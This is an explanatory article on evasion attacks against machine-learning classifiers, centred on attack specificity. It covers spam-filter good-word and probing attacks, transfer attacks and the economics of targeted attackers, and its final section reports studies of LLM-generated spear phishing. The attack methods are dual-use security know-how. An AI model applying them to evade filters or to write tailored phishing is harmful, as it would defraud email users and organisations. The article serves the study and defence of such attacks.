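# Attack specificity in evasion attacks: attacks on one chosen input and attacks on any input

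## How a running classifier is attacked

An evasion attack tries to fool a machine-learning system that is already in use. The attacker sends the system an input designed to get the wrong label, without interfering with its training. Spammers have attacked email filters this way for more than twenty years, and researchers have since used the same general method to fool malware detectors, face recognition systems and road-sign classifiers. The attacks differ in specificity, which is whether the attacker needs one particular input misclassified or would accept any. This section starts with spam filters, partly because much of the early research was on them and partly because a simple filter's arithmetic is mostly addition.

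### A spam filter and its errors

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set. A spam filter takes an email and returns "spam" or "legitimate". Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied two designs that share the same skeleton: a weight for each word, a total for the message, and a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, then the most popular kind, a word's weight is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. A word about seven times as common in spam gets a weight near +2. If it is seven times as common in legitimate mail the weight is near −2, and a word equally common in both counts for nothing. ("Naive" refers to the assumption that words occur independently of one another, which is false but allows the filter simply to add.)

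The threshold divides all possible emails into two regions, and the border between them is the decision boundary. A message deep inside the spam region needs a lot of rewriting to cross the boundary, while one close to it may need only a word or two changed.

A false negative is a harmful input that the filter labels harmless, such as spam in the inbox. A false positive is a harmless input that the filter labels harmful, such as a job offer in the spam folder. Lowering the threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek set their filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, which seems high, though some of that rate came from users mislabelling messages. When they tried 5%, the filters became easier to attack, presumably because a higher threshold puts the average spam message closer to the boundary.

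The weights come from training. Lowd and Meek used 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. A training procedure looks for the function *f* that makes the total loss Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) small, where *x*ᵢ is a past message, *y*ᵢ is its correct label and ℓ is a penalty for getting it wrong. This total is a guide to errors on future messages only if past and future messages come from the same probability distribution, an assumption known as stationarity. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) treats the breakdown of this assumption as central to the security problem. Data drift even without an attacker, and an attacker can also make them drift on purpose. "Viagra" had a high weight because it appeared mostly in spam, so spammers began to write "vi@gra", and the weight no longer applied.

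### Evasion, poisoning and the damage each can do

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained classifier without changing the classifier. A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting classifier is faulty. Older papers call these "exploratory" and "causative" attacks, respectively. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies evasion as a deployment-time attack and poisoning as a training-time attack.

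Attackers also differ in what they want the errors to achieve. An integrity attack gets the classifier to accept harmful inputs, such as spam or viruses. An availability attack makes the system unusable, usually by getting it to reject harmless inputs. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a merchant who wants a filter to block customers from reaching a competitor's web shop.

Availability attacks are much easier for someone who can influence the training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. Their attack emails contained many ordinary words, which the filter treated as signs of spam after retraining. Without access to the training data, a spammer can still put a victim's address in the "From" line of a large campaign, flooding the victim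 with bounce messages, holiday notices and angry replies, but this doesn't require the filter to make an error. Barreno and colleagues found few availability attacks on the learning component of a running system, and suspected that anyone who wanted to cause an outage had simpler ways of doing it. More recently, Vassilev and colleagues list "energy-latency" attacks on neural networks, which are availability attacks that require only the ability to send queries. Most research on evasion still concerns integrity attacks, which in spam filtering cause false negatives.

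### The perturbation and its limit

An evasion attack usually begins with an input that the attacker would like to get past the classifier unchanged, such as a spam email advertising a product. This input is called the seed, and the attacker's change to it is called the perturbation. There is normally a limit on the perturbation's size, because an email that no longer promotes the product is useless to the attacker even if it reaches the inbox.

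Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, write this down as an optimisation problem. For a linear filter the score is

*g*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* records which words are present, *w* holds their weights and *b* is a constant that absorbs the threshold, so that a message counts as spam when *g*(*x*) is zero or more. Given a seed *x*⁰, the attacker looks for the *x* with the lowest score among all messages within a distance *d*ₘₐₓ of the seed. In spam filtering the distance can be a number of words.

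As an invented example, suppose *b* = −3.0 and the seed contains three words with non-zero weights: "prize" (+2.0), "free" (+1.5) and "click" (+1.2). Its score is 4.7 − 3.0 = 1.7, so the classifier labels it spam. Suppose also that the attacker may only add words, that each word counts once, and that the three most useful words to add are "meeting" (−0.9), "agenda" (−0.6) and "thanks" (−0.4).

| Message | Words added | Score | Label |
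|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0 | 1.7 | spam |
| Seed + "meeting" | 1 | 0.8 | spam |
| Seed + "meeting", "agenda" | 2 | 0.2 | spam |
| Seed + "meeting", "agenda", "thanks" | 3 | −0.2 | legitimate |

This seed can get through with a limit of three words but not with a limit of two. Whether the attack succeeds also depends on the seed and on which changes the attacker may make. A blander advertisement with a starting score of 1.2 would reach −0.3 with the first two words alone. If misspelling is allowed and the filter has no weight for "pr1ze", a single change takes 2.0 off the original seed's score, and the message passes at −0.3.

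A score of −0.2 is a fragile success, because the defender can undo it by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore have the attacker use the whole allowance to push the score as low as possible. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that an attack input should be changed as little as possible. They trace the idea to early work on image classifiers, where researchers looked for the smallest change that would flip a label to learn how sensitive the networks were. A security test instead measures how much damage an attacker can do with a given allowance.

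The definition of a small change depends on the type of input. For images, the limit is usually on pixel values, and it may cap the change to any one pixel or the combined change across the picture. Malware must still work after it is altered. In the PDF files that Biggio and colleagues studied, removing content was not feasible, so the attacker could only add content.

### How the attacker finds the right change

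The worked example assumed an attacker who could read the weights. Security researchers call this a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the model, and they study it mainly to learn the worst case. With a linear filter, the attacker can read directly from the weights which words move the score most. With a neural network, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input alters the score fastest, changes the input slightly in that direction, and repeats.

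Most real attackers know less. At the other extreme, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's insides but may be able to send it inputs and see what comes back. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between. Biggio and Roli warn against taking "black" too literally. For example, anyone who attacks a spam filter knows that it reads emails and has a fair idea of what sort of emails it learned from.

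A probe is an input sent to learn how the system decides. A spammer can easily probe a filter by opening an account behind it and mailing test messages to that account. Lowd and Meek developed an efficient method that starts with one message the filter accepts and one it blocks. The attacker changes the first into the second a word at a time until the label flips, which leaves two nearly identical messages on either side of the decision boundary. The attacker then adds dictionary words, one by one, to the message just on the spam side. Any word that changes its label to "legitimate" goes on the list of good words.

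They compared this with guessing which words to add. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained random words. Words common in public text but rare in spam worked far better. The table shows how many added words were needed to get half of the blocked spam through, for the naive Bayes filter and for a maximum entropy filter, which also uses weights and a threshold but learns the weights differently.

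| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text, no probes | 112 words | 149 words |
| Probing for any good words | 59 words (3,083 probes) | 20 words (4,262 probes) |
| Probing for the best words | 29 words (61,982 probes) | 9 words (68,987 probes) |

The guessing figures make the attack look somewhat easier than it is, because they come from the best of four collections of text for each filter. The best collection for one filter was the worst for the other, and a spammer who picked wrongly would have needed 257 words against naive Bayes or 735 against maximum entropy. The probing figures are old, and methods have since improved. Vassilev and colleagues say recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

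An attacker can also do most of the work out of the defender's sight. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses it to prepare the altered input, and then sends that input to the real system. For example, a spammer could train a private filter on spam and legitimate mail collected elsewhere. Biggio and colleagues recommend training on the real filter's own labels where the attacker can get them, because the aim is to copy the filter, including its mistakes. Transfer often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries, but it can fail because the substitute is an imperfect copy.

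Researchers used a similar method on a commercial spam filter. The filter, sold by the email security company Proofpoint, wrote its spam scores into message headers, and bounced emails could carry those headers back to the sender. The researchers collected the scores, built a copy of the scoring model and used it to learn which emails would score well. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes the filter as scoring each word numerically and marking an email as spam if the overall score is too low, which is the linear filter again with the sign reversed. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the leaked number was an interim score that did not directly decide what the filter blocked, the spam rules changed every five minutes, and the vast majority of customers also ran a second engine that the method could not copy. The company rated the severity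 as low. It had an obvious interest in doing so, but its objections are reasonable and apply to transfer attacks generally, because the real system may have parts that the substitute lacks and may have changed by the time the attack arrives.

Vassilev and colleagues count the Proofpoint case as a demonstration by researchers, with no known attack in the wild. Their evidence suggests that criminals use cruder methods. They cite a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of these changes looked like the output of an optimisation algorithm.

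### Three ways of sorting attacks

Most of these distinctions go back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which sorts attacks on learning systems along three independent axes. Influence is whether the attacker can alter the training. Security violation is whether the attack damages integrity or availability. Specificity, the subject here, is how wide a set of inputs the attacker targets. Evasion attacks by definition don't alter the training, and they nearly always violate integrity, so they differ most in specificity. In the worked example, with a limit of two words, a spammer who had to send the first advertisement could not get it through, but one who was free to send the blander advertisement instead could.

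## What attack specificity measures: one chosen input, any input, or many

The two spammers with a two-word limit differ only in what they count as success. In the original terminology, an attack on a particular input is targeted, and an attack with no particular input in mind is indiscriminate. Both terms are ambiguous, because "indiscriminate" covers two goals with very different chances of success, and many researchers now use "targeted" for attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer.

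### The published definitions

Barreno and colleagues introduced specificity in 2006, using the example of a network intrusion detection system, which labels each event in network traffic "normal" or "intrusion". They describe specificity as a continuous spectrum from targeted attacks, where the attacker cares about one input or a small set of inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, where the attacker has a looser goal that covers a very wide range of inputs, such as "any false negative".

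They also drew up a table of each kind of attacker's goal. For an attacker trying to get an intrusion past a running system, the targeted goal is "Find a permitted intrusion from a small set of possibilities", and the indiscriminate goal is "Find a permitted intrusion". Both attackers need only one success, but the indiscriminate one has more candidates to try.

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues expanded their scheme and slightly changed the definition of an indiscriminate attack. It was now one that makes the classifier fail "on a broad class of instances", which sounds like many errors rather than one. Their main spam example still uses the earlier meaning, though. In it, a "shifty spammer" disguises spam to get it past a filter, for instance by swapping common spam words for rarer synonyms. In the targeted version, the spammer has one particular message to deliver, while in the indiscriminate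 version, the spammer has no preference and might alter several campaigns to see which gets through. Barreno and colleagues add that so many trial messages could make the spammer conspicuous.

Their other example of an attack on a running filter is the flood of bounces and angry replies sent to a forged "From" address. A flood affects everything in the inbox, so they think it makes no sense to call it targeted at particular messages. Specificity here refers to people rather than messages, unlike in the shifty spammer example. They call the attack targeted if the attacker has one inbox in mind, and indiscriminate if any of several inboxes would do, as in an attack on an organisation.

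Both versions of the definition appear in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares several authors with the two Barreno papers and has the same title as the later NIST guide. Its summary of the scheme uses the 2006 wording, "any false negative", and the explanation below uses the 2010 wording, "broad class". The paper still calls specificity a continuous spectrum but sorts attacks into two groups for simplicity.

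One group of researchers tried two poisoning attacks on the SpamBayes spam filter. The indiscriminate attack filled the filter's training mail with ordinary words, which made it block legitimate mail in general. The "focused" attack aims to block one legitimate email. The attacker knows some of the words in that email, puts them into spam messages, and waits for the filter to train on them. The filter and the attacker's access are the same in both attacks, which differ only in the range of emails the attacker wants blocked.

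Biggio and Roli describe a spectrum from attacks on "a specific set of samples" to attacks on "any sample". They connect the specific set with an attack on a given user or service, and "any sample" with an attack on any user or service. A specific set can be large, so this definition could count an attack on ten thousand messages as targeted if they were all addressed to one person. "Any sample" is also ambiguous, because it can mean one sample, no matter which, or every sample.

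Other papers use different words, but the ambiguity remains. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) contrasts "a single or few specific samples" with "a wider set of samples". In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) add the names "sample-specific" and "sample-generic", which at least make it clear that the terms refer to inputs. They call an attack sample-generic if it can affect any sample. However, when they describe indiscriminate poisoning in more detail, they say the attacker tries to maximise the model's error on its test data, which means causing as many errors as possible.

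### How the cost of errors depends on the input

The 2010 paper also contains a mathematical version of specificity, in which Barreno and colleagues treat an evasion attack as a game:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm *H*.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure *A* for producing the inputs that the finished classifier will face.
3. The algorithm trains on a dataset *X* and produces a classifier *f* = *H*(*X*).
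4. The attacker's procedure uses whatever the attacker knows about *X* and *f* to produce a probability distribution over inputs. A set *E* of inputs, each with its correct label, comes from that distribution.
5. The defender pays the total cost Σ *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*), summed over every input *x* in *E* and its correct label *y*.

The function *C* gives the cost to the defender when the classifier puts the label *f*(*x*) on an input *x* whose correct label is *y*. A simplifying assumption is that the attacker gains roughly what the defender loses. Because *C* depends on the input as well as the two labels, the same kind of error can have a high cost on one input and no cost on another.

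Attack specificity determines how the cost *C* is spread over the inputs. A targeted attack concentrates high costs on a small number of inputs, while an indiscriminate attack spreads them over a broad range. For a fraudster who wants to get one forged invoice to a company's accountant, *C* could be 1 if the filter passes that invoice and 0 in every other case. For a bulk spammer, *C* could be 1 for every spam message that the filter passes.

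We can't tell from a broad spread of costs whether the attacker wants one error or many. Because the total is a sum, a second error adds as much to it as the first. This matches the bulk spammer's goal, but an intruder who needs only one way into a network gains little from finding another. The intruder's payoff would be 1 if there was at least one error and 0 otherwise, which can't be written as a sum of separate costs for each input.

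The game does let an attacker find one weakness and use it repeatedly. The attacker controls the distribution of inputs, so a spammer who finds one message that the filter accepts can fill *E* with copies of it, and every copy adds to the total. One discovery may then be worth as much as many if the defender doesn't notice the copies, but defenders often do. Biggio and Roli recount that when spammers began putting their text inside images, defenders responded partly by storing signatures of known spam images. The spammers then added random noise to the images.

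### Three goals

Writing out the attacker's goal in full removes the ambiguity. Let *S* be a set of inputs that the attacker could start from, and fix an attack method and a perturbation limit. For each input *s* in *S*, let *z*(*s*) be 1 if the attack makes the system give a wrong output for *s*, and 0 otherwise. The attacker may have any of the following goals.

| Goal | What the attacker wants |
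|---|---|
| Chosen-input | *z*(*s*\*) = 1 for one input *s*\* named in advance |
| Any-input | Σ *z*(*s*) ≥ 1, summed over *S* |
| Many-inputs | (1/\|*S*\|) Σ *z*(*s*) as large as possible, where \|*S*\| is the number of inputs in *S* |

These names are for convenience, and other authors don't use them. Most would call an attack with the chosen-input goal "targeted" and an attack with either of the other goals "indiscriminate".

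If *S* contains only one input, all three goals are the same. As *S* grows, the any-input goal gets easier, because the attacker has more chances and still needs only one success. The many-inputs goal gets no easier on average, because the attacker also wants to corrupt each extra input. The "continuous spectrum" in the early papers mostly describes the size of *S*, not how many members of *S* the attacker needs, which can also greatly change the chance of success.

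A small fixed set of inputs raises the same issue. An attacker with three forged invoices might need all three to get through, or only one. Calling the attack targeted doesn't specify which, although in the 2006 table one was enough.

Specificity describes what the attacker wants, so you can't always tell it from the technique. When Barreno and colleagues sorted the published attacks, they listed Lowd and Meek's good word attack both as an attack on one chosen input and as an attack on any input. A spammer can add words like "meeting" and "agenda" to one particular message they want delivered, or to a hundred messages in the hope that one gets through.

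### What a resistance rate means for each goal

Suppose an attack works on 30% of the inputs in a large population. An attacker who has to corrupt one input, picked at random from that population, succeeds with probability 30%.

If the attacker can instead try 20 inputs, also picked at random, and needs only one to work, the attack fails on all 20 with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. It therefore succeeds on at least one with probability of about 99.9%. An attacker who wants to succeed on as many of the 20 as possible will succeed on 20 × 0.3 = 6 on average.

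The table repeats the calculation for a better defence, which resists the attack on 95% of inputs.

| Result of the attack | 70% resist | 95% resist |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen input falls | 30% | 5% |
| At least one of 20 random inputs falls | about 99.9% | about 64% |
| Expected number that fall out of 20 | 6 | 1 |

The better defence cuts both the chosen-input attacker's chance of success and the expected number of errors by a factor of six. It cuts the any-input attacker's chance by only about a third, and that attacker can bring it back to 99.9% by trying about 140 inputs. To keep the any-input attacker's chance at 5% with 20 inputs, the defence would have to resist the attack on about 99.7% of inputs.

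This matters when interpreting security tests, because most tests report an average over inputs. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025), for example, compares defences for image classifiers by their "robust accuracy", the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Biggio and Roli recommend a curve that shows how accuracy falls as the attacker's allowance grows. Both measures are directly relevant to the many-inputs goal, and to the chosen-input goal if the input is typical. But even a robust accuracy of 95% is little help in judging the risk from an attacker who needs only one success, unless we know how many inputs that attacker can try.

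The any-input figures assume that the attack's success on one input is independent of its success on the others. This is reasonable for random picks from a large population, but not for inputs that are close copies of one another. If 20 messages are identical, either all of them get through or none do. With 70% resistance, the chance that at least one gets through is 30%, the same as for a single message, although the expected number is still 6. An any-input attacker therefore benefits from having varied inputs as well as many of them.

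Real attackers also don't pick inputs at random. An attacker who can choose any input will look for weak ones, such as the blander advertisement in the worked example, and may need far fewer than 20. For an attacker who must use one particular input, the 30% is the chance of success before anyone knows which input that will be. If the attack fails on that input, corrupting a hundred others doesn't help, and the attacker needs a different method or a looser limit on the changes.

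A successful attack can also stop working when the defender changes the system. Barreno and colleagues point out that targeted attacks are more sensitive to movements of the decision boundary, because they depend on how the classifier labels one input or a few. Suppose a spammer has six messages that get through a filter, and retraining the filter blocks each one independently with probability one half. If the spammer needs one particular message, retraining blocks it half the time, but if any of the six will do, the chance that retraining blocks them all is 0.5⁶, or less than 2%.

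### Cases that are hard to classify

A spammer with thousands of variants of one message could count as either targeted or indiscriminate. Barreno and colleagues discuss a similar spammer in one of their poisoning examples and call the attack indiscriminate, because the spammer needs only one variant, whichever it is, to fool the filter. But the spammer has only one advertisement to deliver, so we could equally treat the variants as different perturbations of a single seed. The attack then has a chosen-input goal, and trying variants is how the attacker searches for a perturbation that works.

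A spammer who sends many variants of one advertisement, hoping that at least one gets through, has an any-input goal if *S* is the set of variants and a chosen-input goal if *S* is a set of advertisements. The spammer's chance of success is the same under both descriptions, provided that the resistance rate refers to the same unit. A filter that blocks 95% of the variants may still let the advertisement through nearly every time, if the variants are different enough from one another. Someone who reports only that the filter "blocks 95%" hasn't said whether that means variants or advertisements. The spammer might also want as many of the variants as possible to reach inboxes, perhaps because the filter quickly learns to block repeats. That would be a many-inputs goal, even though the messages are the same.

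An attack aimed at one person can still involve many inputs. Barreno and colleagues call the flooding of one particular inbox targeted, and Biggio and Roli also connect targeted attacks with "a given system user". But suppose a criminal sends 20 separately written phishing emails to the same accountant and needs the accountant to open one of them. There is one victim, but the goal is any-input. With 95% resistance, and again assuming independence between emails, at least one gets through about 64% of the time. A description of such an attack should cover both the people and the inputs, because a defence that is adequate for one email may be inadequate for 20.

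Attacks on one class of images, such as all pictures of stop signs, fall between attacks on one chosen input and attacks on any input. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) divides poisoning attacks more finely, from narrowest to broadest, into single-instance attacks, attacks on all inputs that share a pattern, attacks on a single class, and broad-scope attacks. Evasion attacks could be sorted in much the same way.

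If there are only two headings, an attack on a whole class belongs under "indiscriminate". Even a narrow class such as stop signs has no fixed list of members, and the attacker will never see most of the pictures in it. Cinà and colleagues note that attacks built for specific test inputs aren't expected to work on other inputs, even ones from the same class. Corrupting one picture of a stop sign is therefore a different problem from corrupting stop signs in general. An attacker who wants a system to misread stop signs wherever they appear has a many-inputs goal, with *S* as the set of all stop-sign pictures.

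Physical attacks complicate this further, because one object can produce many inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to fool a sign classifier. An attacker might care about only one sign, but passing cars' cameras photograph it from different distances and angles and in different light, and the stickers have to work on many of these pictures. The attack's specificity therefore depends on whether we count signs or pictures.

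### Choosing the input and choosing the error

A filter with two labels can mislabel a spam message in only one way. With more labels, an attacker may also care which wrong label the system gives. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, introduced the term "error specificity" for this when they extended the older framework to systems with more than two classes. An error-specific attacker wants an input to get one particular wrong label, and an error-generic attacker will accept any wrong label. Their paper is about poisoning, but they say the extension also holds for evasion.

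Biggio and Roli write both kinds of evasion attack as optimisation problems. Suppose that the classifier gives an input *x* a score *f*ₗ(*x*) for each label *l* and picks the label with the highest score. An error-generic attacker starts from a seed whose correct label is *k* and looks for the altered input *x*′ that maximises

max *f*ₗ(*x*′) − *f*ₖ(*x*′), with the maximum over all labels *l* other than *k*.

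This is the lead of the strongest wrong label over the correct one. An error-specific attacker picks a wrong label *t* and maximises

*f*ₜ(*x*′) − max *f*ₗ(*x*′), with the maximum over all labels *l* other than *t*.

The chosen label must now score higher than every other label, including the other wrong ones. In both problems, *x*′ must stay within the distance *d*ₘₐₓ of the seed.

Suppose a picture of a stop sign scores 5.0 for "stop", 4.2 for "yield" and 1.5 for "speed limit". An error-generic attacker has to close a gap of 0.8 and will probably end up with "yield". An error-specific attacker who wants "speed limit" has to close a gap of 3.5. The gaps are only a rough guide to difficulty, because some scores may be easier to move than others. But for a given seed, the error-specific goal is never easier, because any attack that achieves it also achieves the error-generic goal.

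Biggio and Roli tested error-specific attacks on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which distinguishes 28 kinds of object. In one of their pictures, a small perturbation makes the system classify a laundry detergent as a cup. An error-generic attacker would have accepted any of the 27 wrong labels.

Barreno and colleagues didn't need a second kind of specificity, because their 2010 analysis covered only classifiers with two labels and left others for future work. But even a spam filter can have a third label. SpamBayes uses "unsure", so a spammer could aim for "legitimate" or settle for "unsure". Barreno and colleagues argue that most systems still make one basic distinction in practice. A spam filter separates messages the user will see, including "unsure" ones, from messages the user will never see.

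Attack specificity and error specificity are independent. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that an attacker may want a specific error or a generic one, and in either case may want it on particular inputs or on any input. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | One particular wrong label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen input | A man wears printed eyeglass frames so that a face recognition system takes him for a particular colleague | The same man wears frames so that the system doesn't recognise him |
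| No particular input | A gang needs the system to take any one of its 50 members for a particular employee | A vandal wants an image classifier to mislabel as many pictures as possible |

Researchers have used real eyeglass frames both to avoid recognition and to impersonate other people, and Vassilev and colleagues describe the frames as one of the first attacks of this kind to work in the physical world. The gang is an invented example. Its goal is any-input because it needs to get only one member past the system and any member will do, though the system has to mistake that member for the right employee. The vandal has a many-inputs goal and could pursue it with a universal perturbation, a single fixed change that causes errors on most of the images it is added to.

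### Two meanings of "targeted"

In much of the literature, "targeted" now refers to the output rather than the input. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, trace the confusion to whether the attacker is aiming at a particular input or a particular output. In their account, early work on network security mostly dealt with two classes, so the desired output was obvious and the attacker only had to choose the input. Image classifiers can have thousands of classes, which makes the choice of output much more interesting, so researchers began to call an attack "targeted" when it aimed at a chosen wrong label and "untargeted" when it didn't.

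In a footnote, Biggio and Roli declined to follow an earlier paper that used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for specific and generic errors, because the older meaning was already established. Muñoz-González and colleagues have almost the same footnote. Most authors don't seem to have taken the advice. The newer meaning appears in two recent surveys, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), on computer vision, and *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026). It has also spread to network security, where the older meaning began. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) and *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) both use it for attacks on intrusion detection systems.

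Some malware research still uses the older meaning. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) takes its definitions from Huang and colleagues and calls an attack targeted if it is aimed at a limited, specified subset of samples. The NIST guide, which is meant to standardise the field's terms, uses both meanings. In it, Vassilev and colleagues call an evasion attack targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong class the model assigns, and a poisoning attack targeted if it affects a few selected samples.

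Meymani and Razavi-Far take their definition of "targeted" from one tradition and "untargeted" from the other. They define a targeted attack as one that degrades the model's performance on specific patterns or inputs, and an untargeted attack, which they also call indiscriminate, as one that aims to cause any misclassification. By these definitions, an attack on one photograph that succeeds with any wrong label is both targeted and untargeted, while an attack that tries to make a classifier label every photograph "cup" is neither.

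The confusion can lead readers to misapply results. The face verification survey describes targeted attacks as more complicated than non-targeted ones, using "targeted" to mean forcing a particular wrong label. Corrupting a particular input may also be harder than finding any input that works, as the resistance figures suggest, but the survey's remark is not evidence for that.

"Untargeted" is probably the more misleading of the two words, because it suggests that the attacker has no particular input in mind. In the usual image experiment, researchers start with a given picture and look for a perturbation that works on that picture. Biggio and Roli's error-generic attack does this, optimising each altered input separately. An "untargeted" attack that alters a photograph of one person's face so that the system fails to recognise that person is a targeted attack in the 2006 sense.

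## Who attacks narrowly, who attacks widely, and what each can damage

An attacker's motive usually determines which inputs the system has to get wrong. A bulk spammer wants as many messages as possible to get through and doesn't care which. An impostor needs a face-recognition gate to accept one face. A saboteur wants people to stop using the system, which normally takes many errors, although one widely reported error might be enough.

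Bulk spam wastes a few seconds of each recipient's time, or occasionally leads to a bad purchase, and the loss is spread across millions of recipients and their mail providers. It doesn't earn the spammers much either. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) cites an estimate that the owners of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned $2.7 million. Providers tend to notice a campaign quickly because it is hard to email millions of people in secret.

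An impostor can do a lot of damage to one victim. A bank, an employer or a single customer bears the loss and may learn of it only when money or files go missing, because a wrong acceptance looks like any other in the logs. The same is true of spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors each email to its recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches. Barracuda sells email security, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

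Sabotage hurts the system's operator, who loses users, and the users, who lose the system's protection. Barreno and colleagues note that users who notice a system failing may abandon it, and that the risks can be even greater if they don't notice. A saboteur therefore wants people to notice the errors, unlike an impostor, who hopes the one error they rely on goes unnoticed.

### Herley's argument

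In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) asks why so few internet users come to harm when so many neglect basic security. Herley proposes that attackers have costs, and most users aren't worth much individual attention.

Herley sorts attacks by how their cost *C* grows with the number of people attacked, *N*. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of people less than doubles the cost, so *C*(2*N*) < 2*C*(*N*). Bulk email is an extreme case. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million once the infrastructure is in place. In a non-scalable attack, the attacker must work on each person separately, so *C*(2*N*) = 2*C*(*N*). Herley calls these attacks "targeted", a third meaning of the word, which refers to the work per victim.

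An attacker earns *N* × *Y* × *V*, where *Y* is the fraction of attempts that succeed and *V* is the average gain per victim. Suppose a scalable attacker (s) and a non-scalable attacker (n) spend the same amount. The non-scalable attacker earns at least as much only if

*Y*ₙ / *Y*ₛ ≥ (*N*ₛ / *N*ₙ) × (*V*ₛ / *V*ₙ).

Herley's example is a spam campaign of 350 million emails that brought in about $2,800. If it broke even, it cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour on each target can attack 386 people, if that hour is valued at the US minimum wage. The table shows the success rate each attacker needs to cover costs. The $100 in the first column is what each sale would have to bring in to cover the spammer's costs at the rate Herley quotes for pharmacy spam, 8 sales per 100 million emails. The other two gains are invented.

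| | Bulk email | By hand, ordinary targets | By hand, rich targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $2,800 | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| People attacked | 350 million | 386 | 386 |
| Gain per victim | $100 | $100 | $10,000 |
| Success rate needed | 1 in 12.5 million | 1 in 14 | about 1 in 1,400 |

Getting $100 out of one stranger in 14 is hard, so an attacker who works by hand does better to look for richer targets than to compete on success rate. This is especially true because bulk attackers sell so much of what they steal that its price falls. Herley adds that looking for richer targets works only if a few people hold much of the value and the attacker can tell who they are.

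The second condition is often the harder one. In the 2016 paper, Herley supposes that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and that the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker then has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among everyone else. The research can also cost more than it earns. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Even with a stolen bank password, thieves need "mules" to pass the money on because banks reverse fraudulent transfers, and each mule is good for only one or two transfers.

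Criminals may have responded to these incentives. Cisco's *Email Attacks* estimates that their income from bulk spam fell from $1 billion to $300 million over one year, while their income from scams and malicious attacks rose from $50 million to $200 million. Daily spam fell from 300 billion messages to 40 billion over the same year. Herley's 2016 paper puts the earnings of all the world's spammers at tens of millions of dollars a year, so at least one of these sources is badly wrong about the amounts, though the direction of the change is easier to believe.

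The argument applies only to attackers who need a profit. A spy can spend months on one person without ever earning the money back.

### When tailoring costs three cents

In an older experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and tailored ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. But the bulk campaign earned $0.000008 per email. Even if tailoring multiplied its sales by 4.5, it would add at most about $0.00003 per email, far less than any human effort costs. In 2016 Herley still listed spear phishing among the attacks that don't scale.

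Language models have made phishing emails much easier to tailor. Early experiments mostly tested whether the models could write a convincing email. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30–44% of recipients clicked the link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 19–28% for ordinary phishing and 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set of psychological rules. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails inside a large organisation, where about 10% of recipients clicked on the human-written emails and a similar share clicked on the AI-written ones. The models did not research individual recipients in either study.

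Two studies published in 2026 did include that step. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, for *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). The participants thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. An AI tool searched the web for information about each participant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. Czybik and colleagues sent emails to 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its phishing training. They used small open models on a single graphics processor, and each tailored email cost less than three cents. For comparison, a researcher tailored 100 emails by hand, spending at most seven minutes on each.

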